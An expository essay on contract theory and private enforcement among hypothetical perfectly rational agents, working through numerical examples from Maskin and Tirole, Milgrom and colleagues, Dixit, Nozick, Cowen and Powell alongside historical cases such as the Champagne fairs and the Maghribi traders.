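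Suppose Bo is making a part that only Ann can use. It will be worth 10 to her, or 14 if he first spends 3 on a better design. The improvement adds 4 in value, which is more than it costs. But if they agree on a price only after he has made the part, and split its value equally, the improvement raises his share from 5 to 7. He would spend 3 to gain 2, so he doesn't make the improvement. Ann could promise to pay 14 for an improved part and 10 for an ordinary one, but she would then say that every part was ordinary, and Carla could not tell whether that was true.

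Hart developed the theory of such contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. In their theory, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open about its use. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal. But the mine's manager then has less reason to look for better methods, because the new owner can take part of the benefit. Ownership therefore avoids the need for an arbitrator, but only by letting one party give the other orders.

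### Making the parties report what they saw

Hart's theory assumes that the power plant's owners can work out how much they stand to lose. Maskin and Tirole argued that agents who can forecast their payoffs this well can also write a contract that prevents the loss. They built on a procedure by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, which makes the parties report truthfully what both of them know. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, give an example with numbers that fit Bo's part:

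1. Ann announces whether the part is worth 14 or 10 to her. If she says 14, she pays 14 and takes it.
2. If she says 10 and Bo does not object, she pays 10 and takes it.
3. If Bo challenges her, she pays Carla a fine of 9. Ann may then buy the part for 6.
4. If she buys it, Bo gets the 6 and also the fine. If she refuses, Bo pays Carla 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the part.

Suppose the part is worth 14 to Ann, but she says 10. If Bo challenges her, she owes him 9 and can either buy the part for 6, which gains her 8, or refuse and take a 50% chance of getting something worth 14, which is worth 7 on average. She buys, so Bo gets 15 instead of 10. Ann ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, when telling the truth would have left her with 0.

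If the part really is worth 10, buying it gives her 4 and refusing gives her 5, so she would refuse. Bo would then lose 9 instead of gaining 10, so he has no reason to challenge an honest answer.

Bo therefore gets 14 for an improved part and 10 for an ordinary one, so it is worth spending 3 on the design. He can pay Ann in advance for agreeing to the contract, so she gains too. If both reason correctly, nobody pays a fine. Carla never has to judge the part, because she only needs to know what Ann announced, whether Bo challenged her, and whether Ann then bought the part.

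### Describing payoffs instead of events

Maskin and Tirole's main result covers parties who do not yet know what they will need. In a simple case, one kind of part will turn out to be worth 14 to Ann and every other kind worthless, but nobody yet knows which. The contract can require Bo to describe a part later, and Ann can then buy it for 14 or refuse it. Because she would refuse a worthless part, Bo describes the valuable one.

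In the general version, the contract refers to numbered options and specifies which one to carry out, and who pays whom, for each set of payoffs they might have. When the time comes, Bo lists the actions that are now possible, what each is worth to him and to Ann, and which number each one has. Ann can challenge the list, in which case Bo pays her a large fine and she has to back up her challenge in one of three ways:

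- She can show that Bo left out a possible action or included an impossible one. Maskin and Tirole assume that a court can check this.
- She can test what he said about his own payoffs. If he claimed that a job would cost him 8, she can make him choose between doing it and paying 7 to be excused. Someone whose cost was really 8 would pay, so if Bo does the job, he lied.
- She can give her own figures for her payoffs, and Bo can then test them in the same way.

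A failed test costs Ann more than she received from Bo's fine. Maskin and Tirole proved that, if the fines are large enough, the parties get the payoffs a complete contract would have given them. In practice the procedure can be much shorter, because Bo proposes one action and one payment, and the later steps happen only if Ann refuses.

The method cannot recover facts that matter only as evidence. Suppose Bo's hard work makes a good part more likely. The part is blue if he worked hard and red if he did not, but nobody cares about the colour itself. If they had thought of the colour beforehand, the contract could have paid Bo for a blue part, and bad luck with the quality would have cost him nothing. If they did not think of it, no later test can reveal it, because it does not affect what either of them would choose. They then have to pay Bo according to quality, so he bears the risk of bad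 luck.

A coherent agent with probabilities for everything it might observe would already have considered the colour, but an agent that only had better foresight than we do might not have.

### Complexity and renegotiation

Maskin and Tirole's procedures depend on penalties that Ann and Bo might later agree to cancel. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that the freedom to replace a contract severely limits how the original can provide for changes.

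Suppose the part is worth 14, Ann has said 10, and Bo has challenged her. She is supposed to buy it for 6, which would give her 8. If she refuses, Bo owes Carla 9. To avoid paying that, he would offer Ann half of it to cancel the contract, so refusing is worth at least 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 to her. So she refuses, even though his challenge was correct. Bo foresees this and does not challenge, so he gets 10 for any part and has no reason to improve it. The simpler contract fails too, because Ann can refuse the right part at 14 and then bargain to get it for 7.

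Ilya Segal (1999), and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), used this problem to defend the theory of incomplete contracts. In their models, Ann might need any one of many goods. If the contract names one of 1,000 equally likely goods, 999 times out of 1,000 she and Bo have to bargain over a different one, as they would without a contract. A cleverer procedure helps little if they always renegotiate a wasteful result. As the number of possible goods grows, even the best contract becomes hardly better than none.

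According to Hart, this defence assumes that both parties are indifferent to risk, that no third party can take part, and that they can always renegotiate at the end. He says he is not comfortable with these assumptions. Maskin and Tirole show how relaxing the first one helps. Instead of paying Carla, a party whose challenge fails could be required to toss a coin with the other for 1,000. The gamble is worth nothing to Ann if she is indifferent to risk, so she would gain nothing by making a correct challenge fail. It would still deter Bo from making a false challenge if he dislikes risk.

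Another suggestion is a clause that lets either party reveal a secret second contract and collect a large penalty from the other. Keeping the second contract secret then becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains by informing on the other. This may work on people, but post-humans who could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma by reading each other's programs might also keep the secret. The original contract would have to restrict those programs as well.

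A program that holds the money and accepts no changes would be more reliable. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, argue that smart contracts could commit parties to such procedures without a court. The program could destroy Bo's 9 instead of sending it to Carla, so nobody could secretly return it. But it can do this only with money it already holds, and only if the ledger's operators do not reverse the result.

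With a program like this, Maskin and Tirole's argument should hold for these agents. Hart concedes that fully rational parties would have no reason to leave such procedures out of their contracts. He knows of no real contract that uses one, and concludes that people are not fully rational. But being coherent does not give agents the power to commit. Without that power, the arguments of Segal and of Hart and Moore are stronger, and greater rationality makes the problem worse, because rational parties would always renegotiate when doing so benefited them both.

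### When the parties are not quite certain

Even a tiny doubt about what the other party saw can make the procedure fail. Aghion and colleagues consider a buyer and a seller who each have a small chance of misjudging the good's value, though the buyer is much more accurate. Suppose Ann, the buyer, is wrong once in 10,000 times and Bo, the seller, about once in 100, and both values are equally likely at the start. Bo thinks the part is worth 14, but Ann says 10. If he expects her to be honest, he must conclude that he is almost certainly the one who made a mistake. With Aghion and colleagues' probabilities, he should be about 99.5% sure that the part is worth 10.

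So he does not challenge her. Ann can then report 10 when she knows that the part is worth 14, so always reporting honestly is no longer an equilibrium. Reducing the errors does not solve this as long as hers remain much rarer than his. Post-humans who pooled all their observations would not have these doubts, but pooling requires Ann to share hers honestly, and she profits by misreporting them.

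*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of these procedures in which a substantial number of participants did not report truthfully even when both sides knew the value exactly. Perfect reasoners would do better in that case, but small doubts would still be a problem for them.

### How a program learns what happened

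Even if Ann and Bo follow the procedure perfectly, a program that holds their money must be told whether Ann received the part. Developers of shared ledgers call any source of such facts an oracle. This kind of oracle is unrelated to the idealised reflective oracle that Wyeth and colleagues used.

The simplest source is a sensor. If Bo must keep a shipment of food below 5 degrees, a thermometer can sign its readings and send them to the program. The signature shows which thermometer sent the readings, but not that it was in the shipment, since Bo could have put it in a refrigerator. Several thermometers make this harder, especially if the program uses the middle reading. If five thermometers report 4, 4, 4, 5 and 30, the average is 9.4 but the middle reading is 4. Bo would have to tamper with at least three of them to control the middle reading. This protection is weaker if the same company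 made all five.

People or other agents can report facts that sensors can't measure, such as whether Bo did a month's work properly. Suppose five reporters each leave a deposit of 10, and the program follows the majority. If every liar is certain to lose their deposit, Bo has to pay three of them more than 30 in total to change the result. If someone discovers only half of all lies, 15 may be enough. Deposits matter more when the reporters are anonymous. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* points out that parties who use pseudonyms are hard to connect with their past conduct, so reputation may not restrain them.

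Somebody also has to detect false reports. If nobody can check the reports independently, the program can only compare them with one another. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, proposed a scheme that pays reporters for agreeing with the rest. The truth is the most obvious answer for them all to give, so each reporter expects the others to give it and does the same. A jury can work the same way, paying each juror who votes with the majority.

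Everyone telling the same lie is also an equilibrium, and a briber can make the jurors choose it. Suppose the fee is 10, and Bo promises 11 to any juror who lies and ends up in the minority. The table shows what a juror gets.

| | Most others tell the truth | Most others lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Juror tells the truth** | 10 | 0 |
| **Juror lies without the bribe** | 0 | 10 |
| **Juror lies with the bribe** | 11 | 10 |

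With the bribe offered, each juror does better by lying, whatever the others do. So all the jurors lie, and Bo pays nothing because they are all in the majority. He can make his promise credible by locking the money in a smart contract. With five jurors, he needs to lock up only 22, because at most two can be in the minority. Buterin described this attack in 2015 and credited it to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

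An appeal to a larger jury raises the amount Bo has to lock up, to 550 with 101 jurors, but he still pays none of it if the attack succeeds. Secret votes could prevent jurors from proving to Bo that they had lied. Ann could also offer jurors a bribe to tell the truth. These defences make the attack harder, but the jurors' fees still reward agreement rather than accuracy. Some human jurors might refuse Bo's bribe out of honesty, but coherent jurors who cared only about the money would accept it.

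### Which disputes would remain

Omniscient parties would not need Carla to interpret their contract, because they could write it in exact terms and would know everything those terms implied. They would also rarely need her for an event the contract did not describe, if they could commit to Maskin and Tirole's procedure and both observed the same thing. Agents of unequal ability would still have disputes over loopholes, and one who had missed a loophole might want Carla to overrule the literal wording.

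Perfectly rational agents would still have disputes over hidden facts. Suppose a part Bo supplied to Ann breaks, and only he knows whether he skipped a test. Ann can calculate the probability that he did, but she cannot deduce the answer from the contract. The same applies if Bo says he delivered the part, Ann says he did not, and he controlled the only sensor. If a contract lets the parties undo an action, someone must also establish whether the conditions for undoing it have been met. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to reverse AI agents' actions, but treats when to do so as a separate question.

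Ann and Bo would settle many of these disputes before Carla heard them. If both expect her to award Ann 6, and a hearing would cost each of them 1, they both do better with any settlement between 5 and 7. They might still need a hearing if Bo had private information about what Carla would find, as private information led the two countries to war. But Bo will offer 5 or more only if he expects to have to pay what Carla awards.

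## Why would anyone obey a local arbitrator?

Carla can rule that Bo owes Ann money, but she has no police to collect it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model in which Bo would pay even if Carla held no deposit from him and he would never deal with Ann again. The judge in this model only hears cases, keeps a list of people who have not paid what she awarded, and charges traders a fee to consult it.

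### A judge who only keeps records

In the model, traders form two endless lines that move past each other. In every round, each trader plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with someone from the other line. No two traders ever meet twice, and nothing a trader does can affect their later partners, even through a chain of other people. Retaliation that spreads from trader to trader can protect a community that has no judge, but it does not work here, so without a judge everyone always cheats.

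With Carla as the judge, a round goes like this:

1. Before dealing, Ann and Bo may each pay Carla to find out whether the other has an unpaid award on record. Each can see whether the other has consulted her.
2. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma.
3. Either may complain to Carla, which costs something, but only if they consulted her first.
4. Carla finds out what happened. If the person complaining was honest and the other cheated, she awards damages.
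5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. Carla permanently records any unpaid award.

Traders with clean records consult Carla. If two traders have both consulted her and have clean records, they deal honestly with each other. Otherwise both defect, which Milgrom and colleagues interpret as refusing to trade.

Suppose Ann and Bo have their usual payoffs and a discount factor δ of 0.9. Consulting Carla costs 0.5, a complaint costs 3, and she awards 4. Paying the award costs Bo 5, because he has to sell goods at a loss to raise the money. The system works if four conditions hold.

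| What traders must do | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the judge | The fee Q is at most the gain from honest trade, 2 | 0.5 is below 2 |
| Deal honestly | Paying the award costs a cheat at least 2, the gain from cheating | 5 is above 2 |
| Complain | The award is at least the cost of complaining | 4 is above 3 |
| Pay the award | Paying costs at most (2 − Q)δ / (1 − δ), the value of future trade | 5 is below 13.5 |

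Ann has a reason to pay the fee for consulting Carla, even though no later partner would know if she saved it and left others to keep track of cheats. Bo can see whether she has consulted Carla. If she hasn't, she cannot complain, so he cheats and she gets 1 instead of 2.5. If she has and Bo cheats, she spends 3 on a complaint and receives 4. Bo pays because if he refused, he would lose 1.5 in every later round, a loss worth 13.5 to him now. After paying, he has nothing left of the 5 he got by cheating, so he would have done better to be honest.

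Carla has to keep her awards moderate. If an award would cost Bo 15, he would refuse to pay. Ann would expect this and would not complain, so he could cheat her safely.

If consulting and complaining were free, the system could work whenever δ was at least 1/2. Two parties who deal only with each other and retaliate forever need the same patience, so Carla's list makes up for never meeting the same person twice. The costs in the example raise the minimum δ to 0.77. The system still works at a δ of 0.9 in a more extreme case from Milgrom and colleagues, where cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, a complaint costs three times the profit from one, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer.

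In the model, Carla always discovers who cheated. This rules out disputes over hidden facts, which are the disputes rational agents would be most likely to have. If she could be fooled, damages would also give people a reason to make false accusations. *Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit 2004) suggests that excluding cheats, or paying their fines to someone else, may therefore be better than compensating the accuser. But without compensation, Ann would have no reason to spend 3 on a complaint.

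### What keeps the judge honest

Carla could use her list for extortion. Suppose she threatens to report falsely that Bo has an unpaid award unless he bribes her, and would carry out the threat. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which Bo refuses and sits out the round. He expects that if he pays once, Carla will demand all his profits in every later round. A clean record would then be worth nothing to him, so he might as well cheat his next partner. Paying and then cheating would gain him at most 3.5 minus the bribe, while refusing preserves future trade worth 13.5. Carla loses a fee and gains nothing, even if nobody else hears about the threat.

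This equilibrium depends on what Bo expects, and others are possible. If traders expected Carla to demand a bribe of 0.5 each time and no more, Bo would pay it as a second fee, since refusing would cost him 1.5.

Milgrom and colleagues considered bribes from people who have failed to pay an award the hardest problem, and did not solve it. Suppose Dov has failed to pay an award, so nobody will trade with him and he gets 1 a round. If Carla falsely reports that his record is clean, he can cheat Ann and get 5. After paying the consultation fee, he is 3.5 better off, and he can offer Carla most of that.

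The economist Avinash Dixit studied a similar problem. In Dixit (2001), *On Modes of Economic Governance*, a private intermediary sells information about cheats and may also sell permission to cheat. Bo would pay up to 2 for permission to cheat Ann. If Ann then stopped using Carla, Carla would lose her fee F in every later round. With Ann and Bo's payoffs, the simpler version in Dixit (2007), *Economic Governance 2*, requires

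2r ≤ F ≤ 2 − 2r, where r = (1 − δ) / δ.

The fee must be high enough that Carla would lose more future income than she would gain by betrayal, but low enough that traders still make enough profit to care about their records. When δ is 0.9, the fee must be between about 0.22 and 1.78, and when δ is below 2/3, no fee meets both limits. Dov's larger bribe raises the minimum to 0.4. So traders must pay an honest judge well, even if keeping the list costs her almost nothing.

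These limits assume that Ann knows when Carla has betrayed her. In Dixit's fuller model, some traders live for only one round and always cheat, so a cheated customer cannot tell whether the judge was involved. She can respond by leaving the judge some of the time. With a fee of 0.5, Carla would lose 4.5 in future fees if Ann always left after being cheated, enough to deter Carla from hiding Dov's debt. If Ann left only half the time, Carla would expect to lose 2.25 and would take the bribe. But customers who leave more often also abandon more judges who did nothing wrong.

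Competition between judges does not necessarily keep them honest. Dixit points out that if rivals are constantly trying to replace a judge, she has less future income to protect and so more reason to take bribes. A judge may also gain by spreading distrust among people who could have managed without her. Dixit takes his main example from Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder told Gambetta that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a man called Peppe a percentage of the deal. Peppe took 2% for information and more when he also guaranteed quality and payment.

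### Why people who fail to shun must be shunned

Hanson relies on the same penalty as Milgrom and colleagues, but his version requires people to know more. In the Milgrom model, Ann needs to know only whether Bo has an unpaid award. She loses nothing by refusing to trade with him, because he has no future trade to protect and would cheat her anyway.

But an outcast can make some deals safe for the other party. Bo could pay Ann in advance, so that she gains 2 by dealing with him. The community then has to punish Ann for the deal, which is harder than punishing Bo because Carla hears about cheating from its victims, and this deal has none. Ann would lose 13.5 if she were shunned, so she would refuse the deal only if she thought the chance of discovery was above about 15%.

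Anyone who shuns Ann also gives up profitable trade, so they need a reason too. If the community punished people for dealing with Bo but not for dealing with Ann, nobody would shun Ann. She would have no reason to shun Bo, and he would have no reason to pay. The usual solution is to punish those who fail to punish, "ad infinitum", which Dixit calls somewhat unsatisfactory. But a single rule can cover every level: anyone who deals with a person on the list goes on the list. Rational agents could follow this rule without working through an endless series of threats, as long as they all had the same list.

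Hanson does not explain who would keep that list. His proposal has many arbitrators, while Milgrom and colleagues have one judge, so Ann might have to check with every arbitrator before dealing with a stranger. Hanson also lets Bo dispute Carla's ruling before another arbitrator. If half the community thinks Bo defied a valid ruling and the other half thinks the ruling was void, the first half must shun everyone in the second half who trades with him, which could split the whole community.

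Traders must also be able to identify one another. If newcomers start with clean records, Bo can cheat Ann, refuse to pay, and return under a new name, gaining 2 each time. When δ is 0.9, a new identity must cost him at least 2.2 to make this unprofitable, because he does not pay for it until the next round. A community could charge newcomers an entry fee, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

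Tools that make it safe to deal with strangers can weaken shunning further. A hash-locked swap, for example, lets Ann trade with Bo without trusting him, so he has less to lose by defying an arbitrator. The strong claim relies on both mathematical contracts and arbitrators, but arbitrators can threaten less as contracts make more kinds of trade safe. They keep the most power over work like Bo's, which still requires trust.

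Courts can have a similar effect. In another of Dixit's models, people who cheat in a private relationship can fall back on contracts that a court will enforce. Suppose this gives them a payoff of 2 a round instead of 1. Under permanent retaliation, the patience needed to keep a private agreement rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A mediocre court can therefore undermine private cooperation without providing an equally good alternative.

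### What the historical cases show

Milgrom and colleagues based their model on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from across Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They argued that private judges could make trade possible without a state to enforce contracts, because a merchant who ignored a ruling would lose access to later fairs. Their model shows that this system could work, but the fairs are poor evidence that it worked in practice.

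*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) re-examined the historical evidence and found that public courts enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed special wardens for the fairs, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts heard merchants' cases too. One priory's court was so popular that it sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction.

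The counts did use exclusion as a penalty. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. But this threat came from a ruler who controlled the market, rather than from traders deciding individually whom to avoid. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that the fairs controlled entry and imprisoned merchants caught cheating.

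One part of the history does support local arbitration. Merchants could often choose among courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair judgments. But these courts were all public. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, goes further, arguing that medieval merchants had little need for specialised commercial law.

The economic historian Avner Greif makes a stronger case for enforcement by reputation in his work on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents abroad, who could have kept the proceeds. Greif argues in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that agents stayed honest because an agent who cheated one member of the group would lose profitable work with the others. He relied on the traders' surviving letters and documents, only a handful of which contain allegations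 of misconduct. We would expect few allegations if the threat of shunning deterred cheating, but effective courts could also have deterred it.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), reject Greif's account of a coalition among the Maghribi traders. They argue that none of his examples shows that the coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif had answered an earlier version of their argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), where he gave the legal system only a marginal role. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), he accused Edwards and Ogilvie of making their evidence look stronger than it was, in part by citing one legal case 13 times in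 16 footnotes.

Greif and his critics have moved closer to agreement. According to Greif, the critics first called the courts the main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they said the evidence could not show how much courts mattered compared with reputation. Greif accepts that both generally matter. Even if he is right about the Maghribis, they had courts to fall back on, so their success does not show that shunning alone would have been enough.

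Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied an arbitration system that was still operating among diamond dealers in New York, and Dixit describes it using her research. The New York Diamond Dealers Club had about 2,000 members and belonged to a world federation of twenty such exchanges. If a dealer refused to pay an arbitration award, every exchange displayed the dealer's name and photograph in its clubroom. Only 30 to 40 trades a year led to an award in New York, and Dixit guesses that fewer than ten dealers a year refused to pay.

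This comes close to the judge in the model, and it shows that shunning can support valuable trade. But the study covers one industry whose members often had close social ties, so it cannot show what strangers would do. The dealers also weren't completely outside the state, since American courts generally enforce an arbitrator's award.

The system has also weakened. Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that trust among diamond merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* describes pressures on the trade, including cheaper labour in India and De Beers selling directly to consumers. The model suggests that such changes could matter because dealers who expect to earn less from future trade lose less by refusing to pay an award.

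*How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?* estimates, from data on 157 countries over half a century, that state enforcement increases trade between nations by about 15% to 38%. This fairly small effect suggests that private enforcement supports much of that trade. But the traders lived in countries with governments, so the estimate does not show how much trade would survive without any government.

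### Why honest trade shrinks as the world grows

Shunning works only if news of cheating reaches future partners. Suppose the chance of hearing the news halves with each step of distance from the victim. Bo gains 2 by cheating Ann, and when δ is 0.9 he would lose 18 if all his later partners heard about it. If those partners live three steps from Ann, each has a 1/8 chance of hearing, so Bo expects to lose 2.25 and stays honest. If they live four steps away, he expects to lose only about 1.13, so he cheats.

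Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, examined this problem with traders spread around a circle. Each trades twice, each time with a random partner. The probability of meeting someone x steps away is proportional to e^(−αx), so most partners live nearby. Distant partners offer larger gains from trade, proportional to e^(θx). If someone cheats, a person y steps from the victim hears about it with probability e^(−βy).

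Everyone can deal honestly with everyone else as long as the circle is no larger than a critical size. Dixit found that in a larger circle, the distance over which people stay honest is likely to shrink.

At the critical size, Bo is only just willing to be honest with the person directly opposite him. Suppose newcomers now settle on that side, enlarging the circle. If he cheats someone at the same distance as before, the news has to pass the newcomers to reach people beyond them, and some of those people never hear it. Cheating also endangers his future trade with the newcomers, which gives him a reason to be honest. Dixit's calculations show that for plausible values, the loss of news has the stronger effect. If news fades quickly enough, honest trade without a state disappears altogether once the world reaches a certain size.

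An outside enforcer can restore honesty everywhere, but every part of the circle adds to the cost. The enforcer is worth that cost only in a large enough world. Medium-sized worlds do worst because they are too large for reputation to work well and too small to justify an enforcer. Even a large world with an enforcer may be worse off than a small one that needs none.

The Maghribi traders seem to have met this limit. In Greif's account, they rarely hired outsiders as agents, even where honest ones would have been very profitable, and they had trouble finding enough Maghribi agents in new markets. Merchants in Genoa, who relied more on formal contracts and courts, expanded more easily.

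The diamond exchanges suggest a way to raise the limit. Each exchange watches its own market, and the federation passes on the names of people who refuse to pay. In Dixit's simplest model of such a system, the cost of monitoring the whole circle from one place grows with the square of its size. With local monitors who share information through a centre, the cost grows with size to the power 3/2. If the circle becomes 100 times larger, the first cost rises 10,000-fold and the second 1,000-fold. Even with local monitors, the cost per trader rises tenfold, and a local monitor may favour a neighbour over a foreigner.

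### Which limits would bind perfect reasoners

Better minds could avoid some of these problems. They could pass on news without garbling it, keep complete records and compare reports from thousands of arbitrators. Secure signatures would let them prove that Carla made a ruling. If they all adopted the rule of listing anyone who deals with a listed person, none would forget to apply it.

Dixit points to experiments in which people punish antisocial behaviour even when this leaves them considerably worse off, and suggests that this instinct makes shunning easier to sustain than theory implies. Post-human agents might lack the instinct, since an agent can be coherent without it. Agents who care only about their own profits would shun Bo only if they would lose more than they gained by dealing with him.

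The remaining limits would apply even to perfectly rational agents. Carla would be more likely to take a bribe if she calculated perfectly, because she would never be honest out of habit. Agents could replace her list with a program that everyone can inspect, which would make it harder to hide Dov's debt. But whoever told the program that Bo had cheated could take the bribe instead. Agents would also still have to pay for information about strangers, prevent outcasts from returning under new names, and agree on which rulings count.

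Milgrom and colleagues think that states eventually replaced private judges because they enforced contracts more cheaply. If a state can seize Bo's goods, traders do not need to check his record, which in the example would save each of them 0.5 a round. Perfectly rational agents would have the same reason to want an enforcer, if it cost them less than that in taxes and did not use its power to take more.

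## Would a central authority form anyway?

Rational agents could start with many arbitrators and still end up under one central authority. A protection firm might defeat or absorb its rivals, one agent might outgrow all the others, or the agents might agree to combine.

### How one agency comes to dominate

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick 1974) tries to show that a state could grow out of private protection without anyone planning it. People pay agencies to protect them and enforce their rights. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins close to its own base, they end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid more battles. A summary by Essential Scholars (2023) adds that agencies that always agreed would probably merge too, to be more efficient.

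Nozick thought protection was unlike other goods because its value depends on how strong everyone else's protection is. Suppose Ann's agency wins 60% of its clashes with Bo's, and each clash is over something worth 10. Her protection is then worth 6 per clash and his is worth 4. If Bo switches to her agency, it becomes stronger, and his old agency's protection is worth even less to its remaining clients.

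In Nozick's account, the dominant agency at first has power only over its clients. Some outsiders enforce their own rights, perhaps by unreliable methods. The agency forbids them to use such methods on its clients and compensates them with its own protection, at a reduced price if necessary. This means it imposes its rulings on people who never hired it, although outsiders still settle quarrels among themselves.

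Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, objects that this last step violates the outsiders' rights. Even if that makes the agency illegitimate, it could still impose its rulings. Warren also makes an objection more relevant to post-humans, which is that Nozick shows only that one agency could come to dominate, not that one would. Warren thinks stalemates and stable markets are more likely. Reason's *The Anarchist Reply* argues that protection agencies, like other firms, become less efficient above a certain size. This is a good reason to doubt that agencies would merge to save money, but an inefficient agency can still win battles.

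Warren also repeats the libertarian writer Roy Childs's joke that if a federation of agencies counts as a monopoly, then the world's farmers have a monopoly on food. The comparison is fair only if the agencies keep competing and let newcomers in.

### Can agencies cooperate without colluding?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1992 that protection agencies would not keep competing, because they need one another in a way most competitors do not. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, he explains that shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war with a rival, but a protection agency is little use if other agencies ignore its decisions. Agencies therefore have to form a network that can punish members who defy its arbitrators. The network could use the same punishments on members who cut their prices and on new competitors, then divide up the territory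 and start collecting taxes. In *The Costs of Cooperation*, Cowen and Sutter (1999) extended the argument to other groups, pointing out that the conditions that help people provide public goods also support business cartels and racial discrimination.

The economist David Friedman replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen's rejoinder, Friedman thought that agencies that refused arbitration would lose their customers even if the others did not attack them, and that there would be too many agencies to collude. Cowen answered that some customers might prefer an agency that promised never to hand them over for trial, so the network would have to act against it. He added that if there were too many agencies to organise a cartel, there would also be too many to organise this punishment.

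Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, had already found a gap in Cowen's original argument, which assumed that a network able to punish outlaws could punish competitors too. People refuse to deal with a thief because they would probably lose by it, so nobody has to make them refuse. But an agency that refuses to deal with an honest competitor gives up a profit for the benefit of the whole industry, so it will be tempted to deal with the competitor anyway. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, developed this into a distinction between self-enforcing arrangements and others, and put arbitration in the first group and cartels in the second.

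Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accepted that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but argued that arbitration already takes a lot of organisation. Suppose a client of the agency Able accuses a client of the agency Baker. Each agency can press its case or back down. As with Ann and Bo's radio channel, each does best if it alone presses, and worst if both press. An arbitrator can help by deciding which should back down, but the agencies then need ways to choose arbitrators, agree on rules, and admit and expel members.

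Network members can use these arrangements against a new agency, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. They vote to refuse arbitration with Young Guns and to insist that it back down in every dispute. Young Guns must then fight constantly or fail its clients. A member that settled with Young Guns separately would risk expulsion, and might also lose clients to members with a tougher reputation. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel a member, that majority can also force the rest to change their laws.

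Cowen and Sutter's best example is the NCAA, which runs American college sports. Colleges set it up in the early 1900s to make football less violent, which required common rules and a way to identify colleges that broke them. In 1952 it began punishing colleges that paid their players, and a rival association failed to weaken this cartel.

Caplan's distinction is sound, but it does not protect Hanson's system of private law. That system requires people to shun Bo even when they would profit from dealing with him, under threat of being shunned themselves. The same threat would keep them from dealing with an honest newcomer whom the arbitrators had put on their list. Being listed could even make the newcomer dishonest, since a trader whom everybody avoids has no future trade to lose.

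Perfect rationality also makes collusion easier. Caplan and Stringham's argument depends on cartel members betraying one another, because keeping prices high is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But post-humans are supposed to escape Prisoner's Dilemmas by writing contracts. Ten agencies could submit programs that keep prices high as long as the others do. Secret discounts might still undermine the agreement, but only if the programs couldn't detect them.

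Customers might revolt against such a cartel, as the nineteenth-century economist Gustave de Molinari expected. Liberty Matters' *Comment on Roderick T. Long on Gustave de Molinari* (2013) replies that many tyrannies have survived. A better safeguard would be several independent networks. Caplan points out that Visa and Mastercard coexist, and that most crime is local, so agencies in distant cities might need few dealings with each other. Cowen thinks the result would be many small governments, like the Swiss confederacy, instead of one large one. Hanson would also give his anti-trust regulator the job of national defence, and would rely on public opinion to stop it from doing more.

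### An agent that expects to grow stronger

Some agents can also become more powerful than others. Part of James Fearon's explanation of war is that a country cannot credibly promise to show restraint once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell worked out when this leads to war.

Suppose Ann and Bo share a territory that yields 1 each round. With δ = 0.9, the territory is worth 10 in total. The winner of a war would take all of it, but fighting would reduce its total value to 8. Ann would win a war today with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to her. By the next round, Bo will have improved himself enough that her chance of winning falls to 0.3 and stays there.

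If Ann waits, Bo can give her the whole yield of 1 today. From the next round on, he can get 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 by fighting, so he will never leave her more than 10 − 5.6 = 4.4. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96

to Ann, and she attacks. Both would have done better with a permanent agreement that gave her 6.5 and Bo 3.5, since war is worth only 1.6 to him. He would gladly sign one today, but once he was stronger he would break it.

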